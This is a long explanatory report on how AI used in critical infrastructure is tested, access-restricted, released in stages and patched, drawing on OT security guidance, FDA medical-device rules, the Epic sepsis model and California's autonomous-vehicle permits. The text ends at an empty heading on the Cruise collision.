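# Pre-deployment testing and controlled access for AI in critical infrastructure

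## Critical infrastructure, the AI used in it and the four stages of control

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger life, safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport and hospitals. The operators of these services have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when a generator will fail, help a doctor with a diagnosis or drive a vehicle. General-purpose AI models, which developers build for no particular industry, can also find and exploit flaws in the software that the services run on. Governments and companies are responding to both developments with tests before use, limits on who may use a model, gradual release and organised repair. Some of these methods are decades old and come from medicine, aviation and power engineering, while others date from 2026.

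### What counts as critical

The usual US legal definition of critical infrastructure comes from an act that Congress passed shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks. It covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts that officials had trouble applying this definition. A federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and inspectors found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. A later list with stricter criteria held 1,404 assets in May 2021, and the government ranked 88 of them as especially critical.

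The government also divides infrastructure into 16 sectors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates their protection. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, now wants to focus on particular systems, such as grid connections and health care databases, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Andersen does not count AI itself as critical infrastructure, though the data centres behind it probably qualify. An AI rule for the whole health sector would cover a hospital's billing chatbot as well as its ventilators. Limiting the rule to vital systems would require someone to list them, and the first attempt at such a list went badly.

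### Why plant equipment is different from office computing

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as examples. A typical device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps or valves. Staff supervise the process from screens at the level above the PLCs. The next level up contains site-wide systems for tasks such as maintenance planning, and the ordinary business network is at the top.

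AI is already present at most of these levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by nine security agencies from seven countries, places predictive machine learning mainly in the plant. It places large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mainly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves, for instance to spot anomalies.

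The 2023 edition of NIST's guide describes how OT differs from office computing. An office computer lasts three to five years, while OT often stays in place for 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, so many plants run operating systems that no longer receive security patches. An office can reboot a faulty server, but a plant often can't reboot its equipment without stopping production, so the operator must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Timing is also stricter, since a correct command that arrives late may be useless. The worst errors in OT can cause injury, environmental damage or wrecked machinery, whereas an office would usually lose data and time.

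Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants often have a separate safety system, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set threshold, even if the main controls have failed. CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

### AI inside the service and AI outside it

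An AI system inside an infrastructure service may fail, and a general-purpose model outside the service may help somebody attack or defend it. Discussions of AI and infrastructure often conflate these two problems.

AI inside a service can fail without being attacked. In energy, suppliers sell grid equipment with built-in models that predict changes in the grid's frequency, and a bad prediction could mislead the staff who balance supply and demand. In transport, a driverless vehicle may misread the road. In health, a diagnostic assistant may make a wrong recommendation. Sheh and Stanley (2026) include driverless vehicles and diagnostic assistants among their examples in *Concept Note*, a plan for NIST guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. They want vehicles to have redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers, and diagnostic assistants to leave a rationale that an auditor can trace.

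A system that works well at first may also get worse over time. When a plant changes its process, a model trained on the old data can lose accuracy, which engineers call drift. False alarms wear staff down, and staff who rely on the AI lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Losing that skill could do harm because it already seems scarce. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

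A recent example of the outside problem comes from energy. On August 19, 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 controllers, a family of PLCs. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers searched the internet for exposed devices. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) names energy, water, manufacturing and food among the sectors at risk. The evidence for transport is weaker. A blog post, *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), says the US transit agency passed the warning on to transit operators. Hospitals depend on OT for power, water, ventilation and door locks, so attackers could use the same methods against them. AI is also used defensively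 in health. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses AI tools to detect threats to its data, according to GovCIO Media.

It is harder to say how much AI adds to such attacks. The August warning described reconnaissance, the building of attack tools and the use of flaws that were already public. Attackers also succeed with familiar methods. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, where many of the devices had default passwords or none and should not have been online. The more plausible worry is that AI makes attacks easier to carry out. OT used to have some protection because attacking it took specialist knowledge, which put most hackers off. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think powerful models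 are removing that barrier, while also giving defenders new capabilities.

The two problems call for different remedies because different people control the AI. An operator chooses the AI it installs, can test it on its own equipment and can insist on an off switch. It has no control over a model that a stranger uses against it. The developer and the government can limit access to that model, but the operator can only fix its own weaknesses. The problems overlap when an AI system is connected to the plant, because it gives attackers another way in. For example, they can use prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read.

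### The four stages

Control over AI in and around these services has four stages. They overlap in practice, and a system may go back to testing after every large change.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Does it work under the conditions of this service, and what harm could it do? | Results from test rigs and simulated plants; for general-purpose models, measured skill at attacks | Admit, send back or refuse |
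| Restricted access | Who may use it, for what, and with which functions? | Users' identity and purpose, usage logs, security of the model's files | Approve, narrow or revoke |
| Staged release | Did the last step go well enough to take the next? | Errors, incidents and misuse during the last step | Widen, hold or step back |
| Vulnerability remediation | Is the flaw real, who has it, and can they fix it? | A reproduced flaw, a list of affected equipment, a tested patch | Patch, shield or replace |

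Testing comes first. For AI inside a plant, CISA and its partners recommend that the operator start on equipment used only for testing, where crude simulations allow quick repetition. The operator should then move to more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and test in the live plant only after enough of this testing. The guidance gives a hypothetical example of a system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. To succeed, it must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, rarely raise false alarms, and keep its data collection from pushing the network past 80% of its bandwidth.

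A low false alarm rate can still produce more false alarms than true ones when faults are uncommon, so the agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an operator has 1,000 generators and 10 are about to fail. A model that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the sound machines will raise about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones. Staff will soon ignore the alarms, even though the model is right about 95% of the time.

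Testers of a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, must also assess how it could help an attacker. They can test it in a cyber range, a simulated network that sometimes includes simulated plant equipment. Strong performance in these tests may count against releasing the model, even if it would help the developer sell it.

Engineers tested control systems long before AI, but restricting and staging the release of a general-purpose model are recent ideas. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use of the full one (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In May, MIT Technology Review reports, OpenAI recast this as a "staged release", with larger versions to follow while selected research institutions studied the full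 model. It released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) to 1,558 million. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of Oxford University argued that developers should instead let people use a model, typically through the cloud, without giving them a copy. GPT-2 did not meet this standard because the smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely. GPT-3 was a better example, since OpenAI kept it on its own servers and gave access to approved users. Staged release and structured access both returned in 2026, in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in the US executive order of June on reviewing frontier models before release.

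Shevlane argues for restricted access by distinguishing information from tools. A developer who publishes a model cannot publish just enough of it for the good uses. Microsoft researchers once tried this by releasing a chatbot without the code that makes it produce text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot as released, but those who found substitute code online had full use of it. Published copies also spread, and nobody can recall them. These problems apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can check who the users are, cap their queries, watch for abuse and withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous.

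The power to withdraw a model also creates a new way for a plant that depends on it to lose service. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, asks what happens if an AI supplier vanishes overnight. (Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, but the question is fair.) Shevlane grants that some systems, such as autonomous vehicles, cannot rely on the cloud and need protections in the local copy, though these are weaker. Operators can also limit what the AI can access. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in.

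In staged release, the developer or operator then expands what is allowed step by step. Inside a plant, an operator might begin in shadow mode, where the system runs on live data but its outputs have no effect, then let it advise staff, and later let it act within limits. The last step is the riskiest because problems can spread before anybody notices them. The operator should therefore set a minimum performance level in advance and return the plant to conventional control if the system falls below it.

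Developers of general-purpose models are supposed to use the pauses between release steps to gather evidence. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, could change its plan to publish the largest version. Such pauses have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research into social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Staged release works only while access stays restricted, and the paper includes a case where it didn't. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the model's parameters leaked 12 days later.

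The slowest stage is likely to be vulnerability remediation. Someone must confirm and report a flaw, and the vendor must write a patch. NIST explains that both vendor and operator must then test the patch thoroughly before the operator installs it, usually during a planned outage. Some plants must also revalidate the whole system. AI can greatly shorten the search for flaws, and perhaps the writing of patches, but operators will usually still have to wait for a planned outage to install them. Until the patch is installed, or permanently if the equipment is too old to patch, the operator needs a compensating measure, such as disconnecting the device from the internet. If AI finds flaws faster than operators can install fixes, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow.

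### Who does what

Six kinds of organisation share this work. The developer trains the model and, if it hosts the model, controls access to it. A supplier builds the model into a product such as a scanner or a grid controller, and may know little about how the developer trained it. The operator runs the service and bears the consequences. A sector regulator has legal power over safety in one industry. A security agency such as CISA collects intelligence, issues warnings and gives advice. An independent assessor tests or audits a system that it neither developed nor operates.

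Contracts are the main means of control between suppliers and operators. CISA and its partners want operators to require suppliers to disclose what AI a product contains and where the model runs, and to keep the right to switch AI features off. They also want vendors to tell operators when they learn that the AI can give improper advice, which goes beyond the usual disclosure of security flaws. This guidance is voluntary. Private companies own much of US infrastructure, and federal programmes often depend on their willingness to cooperate. The channels for that cooperation have weakened. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security ended arrangements in March 2025 that had supported confidential talks between government and industry since 2006, and a year later officials were still considering a replacement.

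A developer that dislikes an assessor's findings can leave that assessor out of the next round. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who receives early access, so that assessors need not fear losing it. Shevlane responded to the broader complaint that structured access concentrates power in the developer, saying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms.

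US guidance divides responsibility between developers and operators. Under the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 framework, developers should look for dangerous capabilities in their own products, according to *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026). The 2025 OT guidance is mostly for operators. Each group has information the other lacks. A developer may know that its model writes working attack code but not how a particular pumping station works, while the station's engineers know the equipment but cannot inspect how the model was trained.

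## Medical devices, reviewed before sale and updated under approved plans

Most US guidance on AI in plants and utilities is voluntary. The rules for medical devices are stricter, and a maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell one. Congress gave the agency this power in 1976, and FDA applies it to software as well as to physical devices such as pacemakers. The maker tests the software, and FDA's reviewers judge the results but rarely run the software themselves. In the EU, private bodies do much of the equivalent review, called conformity assessment.

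The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier it had 1,451, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Each entry is one authorisation, so successive versions of a product can appear separately.

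### Three routes to market

The route depends on how risky the device is and whether something like it is already on sale.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Usual evidence for an AI device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | Accuracy on stored cases that experts have labelled; sometimes a study of doctors using the tool |
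| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given any special rules FDA sets for the type | Accuracy tests and often a clinical study |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Highest risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for this particular device | Usually clinical trials, plus a review of manufacturing |

Nearly all AI devices take FDA's 510(k) route. It accounted for 1,195 of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025, or 96%, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The maker names an older device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For a program that flags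 suspicious scans, the evidence is typically a test on old scans. FDA wants the test cases to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different hospitals.

The 510(k) route is quick because the maker does not have to prove the device's value from scratch. But if the predicate reached the market on weak evidence, a new device that matches it may be no better supported.

The De Novo route is for the first device of a type, which later makers can use as a predicate. The eye-screening system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, took this route in 2018. It looks for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Among the 819 with fully analysable results, the system detected more than mild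 disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others. This is much better evidence than a test on stored images, because ordinary clinic staff took the photographs and some were of poor quality.

Few AI devices go through premarket approval, the only one of the three routes on which FDA must refuse a device if the maker's production methods fail the quality rules. On the 510(k) route, FDA may withhold clearance for that reason only if the failure could seriously endanger health.

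### Trying out a device that FDA has not authorised

A maker that needs clinical evidence has to use its device on patients before FDA has authorised it, which the law allows through an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk to participants, the maker sends FDA its study plan and may start 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA objects. An institutional review board, the ethics committee of a hospital or university, must also approve the study. For a lower-risk device, the board's approval is enough, though the maker must still obtain consent and monitor the study.

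Some diagnostic tests need no exemption if they are noninvasive and doctors confirm the result by an established method. An AI tool in shadow mode can often meet these terms because nobody treats a patient based on its output, so it can collect evidence on patients currently in care with little risk or paperwork. But a shadow trial can't show how doctors will behave once they see the tool's advice.

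### Changing the model after approval

A maker can often improve an AI model by retraining it on new data. Under the ordinary rules, any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, which would discourage makers from fixing a model they know to be mediocre. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The details below come from the version FDA issued in December 2024.

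The maker first lists the changes it intends to make. FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The device must keep its intended use. Retraining to improve accuracy and adding support for new scanner models can both qualify. The maker also says how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

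The maker then writes a protocol for each change. The protocol covers how the maker will collect new data and keep the test cases apart from the training cases, what may trigger retraining, what score the new model must reach, and how users will learn of the update. If a retrained model misses its score and the maker cannot trace the failure to an unrelated cause, the maker must record the failure and leave the old model in place.

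The last part of the plan is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together. FDA reviews the whole plan along with the device. If FDA and the maker cannot agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

FDA's example of a patient monitor shows what a plan permits. The software tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to reduce false alarms. The plan allows retraining if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the monitor catches) stays within a set margin of the original. FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained model that scores 89.5% in testing meets the sensitivity requirement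 only if the full range of statistical uncertainty around that score stays above 88%. If the model meets both requirements, the maker updates the label, tells users, files the records and ships the new model.

In the forbidden case, the maker retrains the same monitor and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to market the prediction, even though sensitivity and false alarms are no worse than before, because the plan contained no method for testing forecasts. Even a change that is on the list can fall outside the plan. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different standard for the correct answer from the one in its protocol.

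The maker must compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each lost 2 points could take the monitor from 90% to 80%. A competitor that uses the monitor as its predicate must match the version that FDA reviewed, and cannot use a later version until that version has gone through a new 510(k).

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. However, FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, so it relies on the maker's own testing and records. FDA is more cautious about models that retrain themselves in use. It will consider plans for them but suggests that makers set firm limits on what an automatic update can change. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk,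 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### Security patches and lists of components

A change control plan covers improvements that the maker can foresee. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act deals with security flaws, which makers usually can't foresee. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Most AI devices on a hospital network probably qualify.

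The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires the maker to give FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outsiders. The maker must patch known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle, and critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components, including open-source and off-the-shelf ones. If somebody finds a flaw in a common component, the list shows at once whether the device contains that component. FDA can reject a submission that does not comply, according to 24x7's *FDA Tightens Cybersecurity Regulations for Medical Devices*.

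FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, 2026, gives advice on meeting these duties. Under older FDA advice, which is just as important for quick repair, a patch that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device normally needs no new 510(k), so FDA review should not delay an urgent fix.

The duties have gaps. They took effect in March 2023 and apply to new submissions, so a scanner that FDA cleared in 2018 may have neither a patch plan nor a component list, though Congress left FDA's older powers over such devices intact. Section 524B does not appear to cover trials of unauthorised devices, according to FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023). FDA's 2022 draft guidance recommended a smaller set of documents for those trials and a consent form that warns patients about cybersecurity risks. The maker only has to make a patch available. The hospital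 has to install it, and the general patching backlog builds up at that stage.

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns that makers can also be penalized outside device law, under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that defraud it. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses.

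### How good the evidence has been

FDA publishes a summary of each decision, so readers can check what it has accepted. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the summaries of 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56%; according to their summaries, the makers of another 24% had done none. Among the 505, only 41 devices had a prospective study, which follows new patients, and 12 had a randomised one. Fewer than a third had results broken down by sex. Summaries can omit studies that FDA saw, so these counts of studies may be somewhat low. Some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, may not need a clinical study.

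Recalls give some idea of how devices perform after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with its recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls, most often for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

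The early timing suggests that many of these faults were already present when FDA reviewed the device. It is harder to say that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so something about those companies or their products also affects the figures, perhaps higher sales or quicker reporting of faults. A recall can also be only a software correction, with no patient harmed.

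The evidence is also concentrated in a few fields. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers a July 2026 study in *Cureus* that sorted every device listed up to the end of 2025 by regulatory route, specialty and maker. Authorisations had grown rapidly, mostly in specialties that work with images, while many specialties that treat large numbers of patients had few. FDA's experience with AI that reads scans may offer limited help in judging AI that predicts which patient on a ward will get worse.

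### Software that doctors can use without review

Some medical software never reaches FDA. In 2016 Congress took certain decision-support programs out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in its version of January 29, 2026, sets out the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from lab instruments, or patterns from sensors such as a heart monitor.
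- It works with medical information of the kind that doctors discuss, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, so software for patients stays a device.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists suitable asthma drugs from a patient's record can meet all four conditions, but one that reads a chest scan fails the first. The last condition is especially relevant to AI because it depends on explanation. FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. It remains a device because the maker does not properly disclose the inputs, how it kept the training and test data separate, or which factors led to each recommendation.

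The exemption also depends on how urgent the decision is. FDA notes that people tend to trust automated advice too much, especially when they must act fast. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore avoid review, but not if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device.

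In January 2026 FDA also relaxed its approach to programs that give only one recommendation. It still counts them as devices, because a single answer directs the doctor more than a list of options does. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the rules. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment can now go into use under this policy. Congress exempted the asthma program by law, whereas FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules for the antibiotic program and could reverse that decision.

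The maker normally decides whether its program qualifies. Nobody outside the company has to check that the description of the algorithm is accurate, even though doctors need an accurate description to review the program's advice. The government can bring a dangerous type of program back under review, but only through a formal order after public notice and comment.

General chatbots avoid FDA review for a different reason. Whether software is a device depends largely on its intended use, which FDA judges mainly from the maker's claims and conduct. A company that sells a chatbot for reading X-rays has made a medical device. If a doctor pastes an X-ray into a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims, there may be no device for FDA to review, and the agency does not regulate how doctors practise medicine. The Medical Futurist writes that as of September 2026 FDA had authorised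 no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The agency is preparing for some, and on the page for its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* it encourages makers to help it identify products with language models so that a future update can mark them. For now, a doctor who consults a chatbot about a patient is probably using a tool that no regulator has examined for that purpose.

### The Epic sepsis model

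Hospitals have had one bad experience with an unreviewed model. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, included in its software a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it without FDA review and with little independent evidence that it worked.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It did find 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

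The researchers also measured how often the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63% at Michigan. Part of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and when they stopped counting predictions. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. This is a fair point about the threshold, but changing the threshold would not improve the ranking. A lower threshold would catch more sepsis but cause even more false alarms. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

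The 2026 guidance now treats such an alarm as a device. Sepsis software can pass review, as Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore did in April 2024, when FDA authorised it through the De Novo route. But FDA review might not have prevented Michigan's problem, because a model can do well at the hospitals in a maker's application and badly at another where patients, record-keeping and treatment differ.

### The case for lighter review

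FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January 2026 changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Part of the case for the changes is legal. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had held back useful software by adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

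The single-recommendation rule gives the critics some support. If only one drug suited a patient, a maker that wanted to avoid review had a reason to add worse options, which would make the software less useful and no safer. Delay can also harm patients, who go without a tool that might have helped them. A doctor who lacks a reviewed tool may well turn to a general chatbot with less evidence behind it.

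The reply is that the exemption relies on doctors to catch errors, which they are not especially good at. The FDA warns that doctors may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert told them to. Time pressure makes this worse, and a doctor with a full clinic is under some pressure even when no patient is in danger. A poor tool can also spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone publishes a proper test of it, as the Epic model did. Lighter rules look reasonable for programs that match records to published guidelines, because a doctor can look up the guideline. They are harder to defend for a model that has learned its own patterns from data, because a plain-language summary may not let anyone check its answer.

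FDA's procedure has also been untidy. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it issued the new guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The next day it withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The January 29 decision-support guidance still lists that document among the policies FDA intends to be consistent with, though it links to the copy held by the international forum of regulators that wrote it.

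### Who tests in the hospital

Whatever FDA decides, only the hospital can find out whether a model works on its own patients. It can run the model in shadow mode for a few weeks, compare the alerts with what happened to the patients, and count how many alerts staff would have to answer for each real case. It can then set the alert threshold or decide not to use the model. At Michigan, such a test would have shown about eight flagged patients for every one with sepsis.

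Many hospitals use predictive models without checking them on their own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, most of which came from the supplier of their health records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the checks could have varied widely in rigour.

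Hospitals with higher profits and those that belonged to larger systems were more likely to test AI tools. They can afford data scientists, while a small rural hospital often has none and must rely on the supplier's claims, even though its patients may differ most from those in the training data. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary advice that hospitals validate AI tools locally and keep monitoring them.

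## Automated vehicles and permits granted in steps

California lets companies put driverless cars on the road in steps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allows tests with a person at the wheel, then tests without one, and then commercial use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Much of the evidence about driverless cars comes from public roads, with other people around, whereas the FDA judges most medical devices before patients depend on them.

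### The four permissions

| Permission | Agency | What the company must show | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Qualified, trained drivers and a description of its safety case | Test on public roads with someone ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, data on failures and crashes, remote support staff | Test with nobody in the driver's seat |
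| Deployment | DMV | For a driverless car, another 50,000 miles without a driver, and no unreasonable risk | Operate commercially |
| Driverless rides for fares | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and a plan for passenger safety | Charge passengers |

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety driver to have held a licence for three years and to have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten. The company testing the vehicles must also describe its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury.

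The test miles must cover the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours the company designed it for. Before removing the driver from the car, the company must also set up a communication link to remote staff, with a backup, and notify local authorities in writing.

To deploy its cars, a company must list the conditions they can't handle reliably, such as fog or construction zones, and explain how a car will react to them. The company certifies that the cars are safe, and the DMV must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Few companies reach deployment. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and six have permits to test without one.

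The CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV and focuses on passengers. A company's plan must explain how riders will find the right car, reach a human during the trip and get help if someone threatens them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, applied to charge for driverless rides in December 2022 and got permission in August 2023. Each time the DMV has since expanded the area where Waymo may drive, CPUC staff have reviewed an updated plan. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the latest approval, which came on August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's.

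When two agencies split the decision, a local objection can easily go unresolved. San Diego's transit system told the CPUC that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe driving and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. But the transit system, itself an infrastructure operator, had no veto at either agency.

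### What the 2026 rules changed

New DMV rules adopted on April 28, 2026 set the minimum mileages and require the safety case, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also allow driverless heavy trucks in California, which must complete 500,000 miles in each test phase. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must order its cars out within two minutes. The CPUC's requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

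The DMV also replaced its best-known statistic. Companies used to report every "disengagement", when a test car left autonomous mode, even if the safety driver took over only as a precaution. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to step in less often. The DMV now collects reports of hard braking, driverless cars that get stuck, and system failures that force the driver to take over. This is a better measure, although the company still decides what counts as a failure.

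According to a presentation by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, the old rules required companies to report crashes and disengagements while testing, but not under a deployment permit. The state's reporting requirements therefore loosened when the cars began carrying the public. The new rules extend regular reporting to deployed cars.

A company that has already deployed its robotaxis needs new approval to add a type of road, a new area, different hours or a new vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It normally has to drive another 25,000 test miles first. It can replace the software that drives the car without new approval and keep its permit, provided the car stays within its approved conditions. By contrast, FDA would want a new submission, or a plan approved in advance, before a maker significantly changed a diagnostic model.

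The California DMV also gave up some access to evidence. Companies told it that a full safety case would be long and highly technical, so it requires them only to describe how their evidence supports their safety argument, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV may consult outside experts on that description but doesn't have to hire an independent assessor.

### The Cruise collision

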